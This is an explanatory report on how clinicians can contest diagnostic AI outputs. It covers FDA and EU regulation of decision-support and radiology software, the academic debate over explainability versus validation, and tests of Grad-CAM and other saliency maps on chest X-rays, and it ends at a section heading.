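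The prediction period is also an imperfect guide to how much time a clinician has. A hospital doctor might have an hour to consider a 24-hour prediction, while a family doctor has five minutes for a ten-year one.

In Europe, Rule 11 would put both cardiovascular products in class IIa or higher. Even the longer-term estimate would therefore come under the AI Act's high-risk duties once they apply, unless the pending reform removes them.

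### Single recommendations

The longer-term estimate goes unregulated only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the law against it. In 2022 the agency said that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. It still says that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements, the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

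Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. Criterion 4 still applies to such software, so the clinician must be able to review the basis of the answer.

Supporters see this as a correction. Covington argues that the 2022 policy seemed to make developers list several options even when good practice allowed only one. Senator Bill Cassidy had objected that the earlier guidance departed from the Cures Act, and the new version has provoked less backlash, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

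Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also object that the agency made substantial changes without asking for public comment. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

That gap matters for contesting an output because the developer decides in advance whether only one option is appropriate, a judgment the clinician is supposed to make. Still, adding treatments no doctor would choose to the list would not help anyone.

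Gonzalez and Newberger say that single-recommendation software still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA could withdraw its discretion later. Their reading fits the text better than that of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's briefing, which describes such software as potentially "non-device". Cooley makes a stronger point about automation bias, for which the FDA cites only a 2004 engineering paper. Newer experiments with clinicians would support the agency's concern better.

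### Device classes and radiology types

Software that remains a device goes into one of three classes, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) and high risk (Class III). Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II. Their manufacturers generally use the 510(k) process and must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use a separate route, De Novo. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

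For radiology software, the device type is more informative than the risk class. Title 21 of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists four relevant types. All are in Class II, but each has its own "special controls", which are extra requirements for that type.

| Type and section | What the software does | What the manufacturer must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage (892.2080) | Notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image needs review | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
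| Detection (892.2070) | Marks or highlights areas that may be abnormal | Better performance by clinicians who use it |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Better performance by clinicians who use it |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds, locates and characterizes fractures, lesions or other findings | Better detection or diagnosis by clinicians who use it |

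None of these special controls requires the software to explain a particular output, or requires the manufacturer to report separately how clinicians performed when the software was wrong. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement with a product that improves average performance but misleads clinicians in a minority of cases.

### A heatmap on the pneumothorax flag

Under section 892.2080, a triage device can't mark, highlight or otherwise point users to a specific location in "the original image". It also can't remove cases from the reading queue, and it must operate alongside the normal standard of care. A product that places a heatmap over the upper right chest on the original X-ray therefore doesn't fit the triage type.

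This rule explains why none of the triage products in McNamara and colleagues' review marked the image. The filing for Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which Innolitics republishes, shows how the rule affects a product that looks for pneumothorax. The software gives one result for the whole X-ray, and the manufacturer does not intend it to direct attention to any part of the image.

The restriction is sensible because a radiologist can examine each X-ray as she normally would if the software only changes the order of the worklist. A mark on the image may change where she looks and what she concludes, so the manufacturer should have to test its effect on her reading, as the detection rules require. Chest-CAD, an example in RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, is a detection product that highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays.

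A manufacturer might try to avoid the restriction by putting the heatmap on a separate copy, since the rule refers to "the original image". This argument seems weak if the copy shows the radiologist where to look on the original. Seeking clearance for a detection function as well would be safer. A detection device is not for triage, so a product that both reorders the worklist and marks the X-ray would presumably need to meet both sets of rules.

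A buyer who wants a heatmap should therefore not specify a triage-only device. But clearance for detection doesn't establish that the heatmap shows what produced the score. Section 892.2090 requires manufacturers to test the accuracy of any location the software gives, which means checking whether the mark falls on the abnormality. A mark could fall on a collapsed lung even though a nearby chest drain had produced most of the score.

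### The failed attempt to skip FDA review

In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let some manufacturers sell new products of these four types without 510(k) clearance. The company argued that radiologists would readily detect any changes affecting safety or effectiveness, by looking at the images or through routine testing.

The FDA rejected that argument in a letter of 1 April 2026, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before the patient's true diagnosis is available. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency also reported that, over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results.

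A radiologist may be able to rule out a collapsed lung by looking at the image again, but with many suspicious lesions a second look won't settle whether the radiologist or the AI is right. This is an important limit on relying on clinicians to contest outputs.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) raised the concern that exempt devices wouldn't have public 510(k) summaries, the main source of public information about a device's performance and limits. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted the agency to require a public "model card", a short standard summary, for each AI product.

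The College also suggested that the FDA could drop the requirement to show improved reader performance if it limited use to physicians qualified to interpret images on their own. That restriction would not make up for the lost evidence on whether clinicians catch errors, which a test of the software alone can't provide.

### Transparency and uncertainty

The special controls require manufacturers to provide labeling that describes the patients for whom the device is suitable, summarizes the performance tests and warns of situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality. For combined detection and diagnosis software, the labeling must also explain how to interpret the output. Like Article 13 of the AI Act, these controls probably don't require a reason for each result.

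The rule for triage software requires manufacturers to report the statistical uncertainty of their test results, for example as confidence intervals. Qure.ai's product has a sensitivity of 94.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 97%. This interval describes uncertainty about the software's overall sensitivity. It doesn't tell the radiologist the probability that the flag on a particular patient's X-ray is wrong, and the rule doesn't require the manufacturer to provide that probability.

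The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency and how they should design, deploy and maintain their products. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that it also outlines how developers should address transparency and bias. The draft includes a sample model card. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

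The FDA put the final version of its 2025 draft guidance on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a draft on generative AI. A manufacturer can use the 2025 draft to anticipate the FDA's questions, but a buyer shouldn't treat it as a standard that products already meet.

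The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on generative AI devices, which produce content such as text, and may eventually assess their risk differently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a scheme with two axes, how independently the device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants refinements. An approach like this would make clinicians' oversight a direct part of the risk assessment, much as COCIR has proposed in Europe.

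### The rule on source attributes

Another set of federal rules has covered predictive tools in electronic health records, including some that the FDA doesn't regulate. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programs. Under the HTI-1 rule, developers of certified software had to give users information, called "source attributes", about the predictive tools they supplied with it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this information was meant to help users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

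The duty began in January 2025 and covered 31 attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. A hospital could use this information to question a sepsis alert that the developer had never tested on patients like its own. A doctor couldn't have learned from it why the alert had sounded for a particular patient.

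The rule didn't normally apply to the pneumothorax flag either. As Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes, it covered tools supplied as part of certified health IT, and hospitals often buy radiology software separately.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the source attributes as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulatory rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some merit, because publishing 31 facts about a tool doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. But the duty had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit.

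ONC finalized HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it keeps the proposed AI changes, eliminating both the source attributes and the associated risk-management duty. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts on 1 January 2027.

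Criterion 4 still gives developers of unregulated tools a reason to disclose much of the same information. But it has no fixed list of 31 items, and the FDA doesn't check the disclosures before those tools go on sale.

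## Deciding what a clinician must know to contest an output

Neither European nor American law settles how much a clinician must know before she can contest an output, and researchers disagree about whether she needs an explanation at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides in 34 papers and found no consensus or trend toward one.

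A clinician can check some diagnostic outputs with her own eyes and others not at all. That difference probably affects what she needs to know more than the device's risk class does, yet much of this dispute treats all outputs alike.

### The case for requiring explanations

Clinicians have to justify their decisions. If a radiologist relies on a software flag to report a collapsed lung, a patient, a colleague or a court may ask her why, and "the software flagged it" is a poor answer. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, examined explainability from technological, legal, medical, ethical and patients' perspectives and concluded that clinical AI needs to be explainable. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, one of whom asked how a doctor could feel comfortable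 taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought".

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Sune Holm, 2023) discusses a system that ranks treatments for breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The clinician can tell the patient that the system is accurate and list the side effects. She can't say why it ranked this operation above less drastic ones, so she and the patient can't properly deliberate about it. Holm concludes that clinicians need explanations when they share a decision with the patient, but allows that proven accuracy may be enough in other cases. His argument therefore applies better to a choice of treatment than to a pneumothorax flag, because a patient's values don't affect whether her lung has collapsed.

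*To explain or not to explain?* gives the more practical reason that an explanation can let clinicians check whether a system relies on an artifact, as the models that responded to chest drains did.

Opponents answer the argument from responsibility by comparing software to clinical practice guidelines. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity*, about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them every day and justify their decisions using everything they know about the patient. This answer works well for a radiologist, who has the X-ray in front of her, but is much weaker when the software supplies the only evidence.

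### What patients would need, and what a heatmap gives them

Patients may also want to contest a diagnosis. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue that patients cannot exercise a right to contest without the necessary information. They derive 13 pieces of such information, grouped into four dimensions, from patients' rights to privacy and to protection from harm and discrimination.

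| Dimension | What the patient should be able to learn | What a heatmap provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of data | The types of personal data used; where they came from | Nothing |
| Bias | The training data; who labeled them; any tests for bias | Nothing |
| Performance | How well the system performs; how the developer tested it; the key inputs behind this diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision | Part of the key inputs |
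| Division of labor | What the AI did; what the professionals did; who is responsible | Nothing |

A heatmap covers part of one of 13 items. A confidence score might cover part of another, because it relates to how probable the alternatives are.

Ploug and Holm would require a hospital to tell patients that it used AI advice, and to have the rest of this information available for any patient who contests the result. They call this demand modest because it doesn't require anyone to trace the model's calculations and so doesn't make the model less accurate. That is fair for 12 of the items, which a manufacturer or hospital can write down. The key inputs are harder to supply because, for a neural network that reads X-rays, someone has to estimate them with a post hoc method, and the estimate may not be faithful to the model.

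Five years later the same two authors were more skeptical of such methods. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), they conclude that these explanations will only rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result. A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor ruled it out, and a heatmap for one condition doesn't compare it with another. A patient who suspects a commercial motive wants to know who developed the software.

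Their list suits a patient who contests a diagnosis afterward and has weeks to do it. A radiologist has perhaps a minute and already knows who is responsible. She can work with a shorter list, but it has to help her with her current patient.

### The case for validation instead

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London made the best-known argument against requiring explanations. He values accuracy above explainability and points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribe lithium because evidence shows that it helps, although nobody fully understands how. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* extends the point to diagnosis, citing estimates that up to two-thirds of patients never receive a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

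One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that lithium, however it works, works the same way in every hospital, whereas a model that relies on chest drains may fail on patients who haven't been treated yet. London's defenders can reply that a separate test on patients without drains would expose the problem without explaining any single output. That is true if someone thinks to run the test. Explanations can help developers think of it, so a heatmap may be more useful during development than in the reading room.

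Other critics worry that explanations give people false reassurance. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe how current methods can fail and mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues (2021) say post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

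In the pneumothorax case, the heatmap marks an area without showing what in that area affected the output, so the radiologist has to supply the reason herself. If she already suspects a collapsed lung, she will probably assume the model found the same edge she did, because people tend to confirm what they already believe.

Sune Holm replies that an explanation doesn't have to match the model perfectly to be genuine. The ideal gas law, for example, simplifies how real gases behave but still explains a great deal. However, physicists know when the gas law fails, while a radiologist usually doesn't know when a heatmap does. Holm accepts that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models, so he is expressing a hope about future methods more than defending current ones.

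*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* concludes that the arguments rule out unexplained AI that decides by itself, but not unexplained AI that a clinician oversees. The same review cites a finding that radiologists struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones as a reason to doubt the value of explanations. The finding is just as much a reason to doubt oversight, because clinicians can't make an unexplained model safe if they can't recognize its wrong outputs.

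### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both positions. In a 2019 paper she argued that when the stakes are high, developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

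The strongest objection concerns accuracy. Take all the algorithms that could do a certain task, and then only the explainable ones among them. The best algorithm in the smaller group can't be more accurate than the best in the larger group:

best accuracy (explainable algorithms) ≤ best accuracy (all algorithms)

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* treats it as a mathematical truth that the best of all possible algorithms performs at least as well as the best interpretable one. This is true, but it doesn't show that requiring interpretability makes diagnosis worse in practice. The two algorithms may perform equally well, in which case the requirement doesn't reduce performance. Developers also have limited data, so they can't reliably find the best of all possible algorithms. And the inequality compares algorithms working alone, whereas a patient receives the joint judgment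 of an algorithm and a clinician.

Röber and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with an interpretable model and moving to a black box only if it performs sufficiently better. A buyer can ask the manufacturer for this performance comparison. But a clinician can't necessarily check an interpretable model's answers. She might learn that a model adds two points for a history of smoking and still not know whether its total is right for her patient.

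### Whether explanation should rise with risk

A clinician's need for an explanation depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and on whether she could discover the error without an explanation. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Ploug and Holm quote, called for explanations "calibrated to the level of risk based on the context", but a risk class measures only the potential harm.

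*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, which a person can't confirm without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds by tracing it. This works however the AI found the path, even if the drawing doesn't reflect that process.

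Fok and Weld compared 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow verification, and 21 of those showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score also achieved a gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and only one of the 29 tasks was medical.

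Applied to diagnostic AI, their idea separates outputs that a risk class may lump together.

| Output | What the clinician can check | What else she needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An organ's outline on a scan | Whether the line follows the organ's edge | Time, and a tool for correcting the line |
| A pneumothorax flag | Whether she can see a collapsed lung, though she may miss a small one | The suspected location, error rates by size, and further imaging if she is in doubt |
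| A five-year cancer risk of 6% | Whether the inputs are correct | Evidence that the score is calibrated for such patients, and the inputs that influenced it most |

If an AI outlines an organ incorrectly for radiotherapy, the beam may hit healthy tissue and cause serious harm. The clinician still has little use for an explanation of the outline, because she can see where it leaves the organ and redraw it.

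A mark on an X-ray helps a radiologist confirm a pneumothorax that is really there, but finding nothing at the mark doesn't rule out one elsewhere in the lung. Fok and Weld point out a similar limit in their maze example, where a proposed path that fails doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

Nothing visible today would show a clinician that a five-year cancer risk of 6% is correct, and waiting five years wouldn't settle it for one patient. She would have a 94% chance of staying free of cancer if her true risk were 6% and a 97% chance if it were 3%, so her good health would hardly distinguish the two. Checking the score requires outcomes from a group of patients. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 6%, about 60 should develop cancer within five years. If only 30 do, the score is twice as high as it should be.

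The FDA treats longer-term cardiovascular risk estimates leniently on the assumption that the clinician has time to review their basis. This fits the distinction badly, because time lets her catch a wrong blood pressure or an irrelevant variable but doesn't let her establish that the percentage is right. Such an estimate could be in a lower risk class than the radiotherapy outline and still require much more explanation. A higher risk class is a good reason to demand stronger evidence that the software works and that clinicians catch its errors, but it is a poor guide to how much explanation to put on the screen.

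Checking the output also avoids two problems with checking the model's reasons. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung. It can also reach the correct answer for a bad reason. If the heatmap highlights a chest drain, the radiologist has good grounds to distrust the model, but she still has to read the X-ray herself because the patient may have a collapsed lung.

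Fok and Weld infer that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. That is right for one X-ray, but a radiologist may use the same software thousands of times, and Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help her learn how it tends to behave. A manufacturer that wants to fix an error also needs to know what caused it.

### What clinicians ask for

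Interview studies suggest that clinicians want more than a reason for the output. About half of the clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed wanted background on the model, such as its training data and how the developer had validated it. Some wanted to see how certain each prediction was. They tended to prefer, of the three types of explanation they were shown, a chart of how much each input had contributed, because they could read it at a glance. But some were suspicious of how simple it was, and one found that simplicity almost unbelievable for a complex decision.

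In an earlier study that Röber and colleagues summarize, pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal a tool's decisions were. A clinician in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* wanted to know the criteria behind a result, asking "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?"

However, clinicians don't always insist on understanding the software. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 studies with more than 1,000 participants. In one, staff at an American hospital already using sepsis software were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it. Many of the other studies asked about hypothetical software, which makes the answers less informative.

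These wishes are not evidence that explanations help. Fok and Weld note that explanations can make people more confident in their decisions, and more convinced that an AI is useful, without improving those decisions.

Clinicians may not know what explanations they want until they disagree with an output. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian team whose software estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. When the developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need, the clinicians couldn't say. So the team started with a risk score without an explanation, showed it only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, and waited for questions.

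The first infant's score agreed with the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The second infant's score was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child, and one of them asked to see what in the video the score was based on. The developers had expected to need technical explanations such as heatmaps. Instead they drew a graph of the model's score for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the stretches that had raised the score. For the third infant, the clinicians replayed the end of the video and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

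For the eighth infant, the software put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

The graph breaks the score into pieces small enough for an expert to check, as Fok and Weld would recommend, but it doesn't explain the score. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and it didn't measure whether the graph improved decisions. A clinician who asks "What did I miss?" might go on to take a careful second look or simply defer to the machine.

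### Five questions for the contesting clinician

A clinician who doubts an output needs answers to five questions. Some answers require information about the system, some require an explanation of the output, and one requires a statement of uncertainty.

| Question | Information that answers it | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this patient within the system's scope? | The intended patients and image types, the exclusions, and who was in the training and test data | System |
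| What evidence did it use? | The inputs, any that were missing or faulty, and what in them determined the output | Explanation |
| How often is it wrong on such patients? | Error rates for similar patients, adjusted to how common the condition is locally | System |
| How sure is it here? | A calibrated confidence score | Uncertainty |
| What would change the output? | The threshold, and the change in the inputs that would reverse the result | Explanation |

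The question about scope comes first because it can make the others unnecessary. If the manufacturer tested the pneumothorax software only on standing patients and this patient was lying down, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the flag before she looks at the score or the heatmap. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The photographers don't need an explanation of each picture, because they know where the automation fails.

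A heatmap gives a clinician only part of what she needs to know about the evidence for an output, because it shows only a location. If the output is a risk estimate from medical records, she should at least see the values the software used, since she can spot and correct an error such as a wrong smoking history.

Error rates are most useful when they describe patients like the one being diagnosed. If the suspected pneumothorax is small, GE's 75% sensitivity for small ones is more useful to the radiologist than its overall sensitivity. She also needs a realistic idea of her own error rate, because she should generally go with whichever judgment is more likely to be right on this kind of case, hers or the AI's.

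The radiologist can also check the answers about error rates and certainty against each other. If the scores were calibrated, every X-ray above the threshold of 0.50 would have at least an even chance of showing a pneumothorax, so at least half of the flags would be right. Qure.ai's figures implied that only 35% of flags would be right at a hospital where 2% of X-rays show the condition. If the software in the pneumothorax case performed like that, its scores would be too high on average, and the radiologist would have reason to doubt that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of pneumothorax.

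When software bases an estimate on a patient's record, a clinician can correct an input and run the software again to see how the output changes. If the software flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray, she can ask for another image with the patient in a slightly different position. A line caused by a skin fold will usually shift or disappear, while a collapsed lung should still be visible. If the line has gone and the software no longer flags the image, she can reject the first flag for a reason that a colleague can check.

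## Testing a saliency map

In the pneumothorax case, the heatmap covers the upper right chest, where the radiologist has found a skin fold. She can attribute the flag to the fold only if the map shows what raised the model's score. Researchers can test saliency maps in several ways, and the popular methods pass some tests and fail others.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that researchers now often use on medical images. It works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in successive layers. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and its numbers record how strongly that pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM turns the channels into a heatmap in four steps:

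1. Choose an output, such as the score for pneumothorax.
2. For each channel, calculate how much the score would rise if the channel's values rose slightly, averaged over the grid. This is the channel's weight.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
4. Set negative values to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and color it.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a convolutional network whose final grid had 10 × 10 cells, which makes its saliency maps coarse. On an X-ray 40 cm wide, each cell is about 4 cm wide, so the map can't separate a chest drain from the edge of a collapsed lung beside it.

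A tiny example shows how the map relates to the score. The grid has four cells and the network has two channels.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel 1 (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 (weight 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map's values add up to 5. Many networks compute the score with a "pooling head", which averages each channel over the grid, multiplies each average by the channel's weight, and adds the results to a fixed number called the bias. Here the averages are 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, so:

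score − bias = (1 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

If the bias is zero, the raw score is the sum of the map divided by the number of cells, 5/4 = 1.25. The software converts this to about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM's own weights are a quarter of those in the table, because raising one of the four cells raises the average by only a quarter as much. Its map therefore has the same pattern, but its values are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25 without being divided.

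The same relation holds for every image in a network with a pooling head. The map shows how the evidence that makes up the score is distributed over the image, so a strong heatmap gives a radiologist no independent evidence that a score of 0.80 is correct.

Unlike the score, the map shows where the evidence is. If the 4 had been in the bottom left, the map would have changed but the score would not. But location helps a clinician spot a wrong flag only if the misleading evidence is somewhere implausible. A skin fold over the lung is in a plausible place, so its location would not reveal the error.

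Step 4 also hides evidence against the flag from the radiologist. Suppose a third channel detects normal lung markings that reach the chest wall, which is a sign against pneumothorax. It has a value of 4 in the top right and a weight of −0.5. The score falls by 0.5, but the heatmap doesn't change, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

LIME and SHAP, two other common methods, don't need the network's channels. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a simple formula that weights each patch by how much it raised the score. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each X-ray. SHAP takes the difference between this image's score and the average score of some reference images. It uses a rule from game theory to divide that difference among the pixels, according to how much each one changes the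 score in combination with others. Both methods take much more computing than Grad-CAM, and the three can disagree. For the convolutional network, how much LIME's maps concentrated on the chest correlated only weakly with how much Grad-CAM's and SHAP's did (0.06 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

### Randomizing the model

The first test is whether the map changes when someone scrambles the model. If it doesn't, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

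In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as did simple maps of how sensitive the score was to each pixel. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random.

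A second version of the test used models trained on shuffled labels, so that there was no real relation between image and label to learn. Grad-CAM's maps changed again. Guided Backprop's changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Guided Backprop's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs and the lung border, so a radiologist who saw a similar map could easily believe that the model had relied on the right structures.

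The results depend on how researchers run the test. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if scrambling the model changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Guided Backprop passed this version. It also passed a modified check in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which found that the outcome depends on the task and the data.

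Grad-CAM has a more consistent record. It passed in Adebayo's and Arun's experiments, and with both networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested. When they randomized only the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13).

A manufacturer can run this test without clinicians or new patient data, so a buyer can reasonably expect to see the result. Failure is a good reason to leave a map out of a product. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, and the map may still not highlight what determined the score.

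### Comparing the map with radiologists

The second test is whether the map highlights the places radiologists would mark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heatmaps would let physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. It reports on a 2022 analysis led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, which tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions.

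Two radiologists outlined the findings on a set of chest X-rays, now public as CheXlocalize, and three others marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. All seven saliency methods tested located findings less accurately than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM did better than most, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. A small pneumothorax can be a thin sliver of air at the edge of the lung, so a coarse heatmap is poorly suited to locating it.

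Chapagai and colleagues tested their own models on the same benchmark. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outlined finding in 57.5% of 520 cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by radiologists. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the transformer's training data, the brightest point of its map never fell inside a pneumothorax.

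Even these figures may overstate how well the maps locate findings. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map that highlighted the middle of every chest would find it without using anything about the patient. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested for this by drawing a box around the highlighted area and then moving the box elsewhere on the X-ray without changing its size. A box fixed in the center of the image correctly located an enlarged heart every time. In one dataset, Grad-CAM and the earlier CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings. On CheXlocalize, they did so on two or three of eight to ten findings. Radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the test can be passed.

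Qiu also found that small choices in scoring affect the result. Raising the cutoff for what counted as highlighted increased CAM's success rate from 53% to 59%, even though the maps stayed the same.

GE reports that its overlay touched at least part of 98.1% of pneumothoraces. A large enough overlay could touch most of them by chance. A buyer should ask how often an area of the same size, placed elsewhere in the lungs, would have touched them.

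Arun and colleagues compared saliency maps for pneumothorax with a single fixed map, which they made by averaging all the outlined pneumothoraces in their training and validation images and used for every patient. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, the fixed map scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM was not significantly better. The best saliency method, XRAI, scored 0.224, and a model trained specifically to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.404. They therefore recommend using a model trained to locate abnormalities when the user wants to know their location. That is sound advice for a buyer, since many radiologists mainly want to know where to look.

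However, agreement with radiologists doesn't establish that a map is faithful to the model. If the model relies on a chest drain, an accurate map highlights the drain and fails the location test. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) explains that a correct diagnosis matches the patient's condition, while a correct explanation matches the model's decision process.

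A map that locates findings better can be less faithful. Qiu combined CAM with a second map showing how unusual each part of the X-ray was compared with other people's X-rays. The combination located findings better than CAM or Grad-CAM but was the least faithful of the three. Qiu measured faithfulness by covering parts of the image and checking whether the score changed most where the map was brightest.

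Selvaraju and colleagues had run a similar test on everyday photographs. The correlation between Grad-CAM's maps and the effects of covering each part of an image was 0.254. This was higher than for the older methods they compared it with, but still low for a map that is supposed to show what the model used.

### Repeating the map

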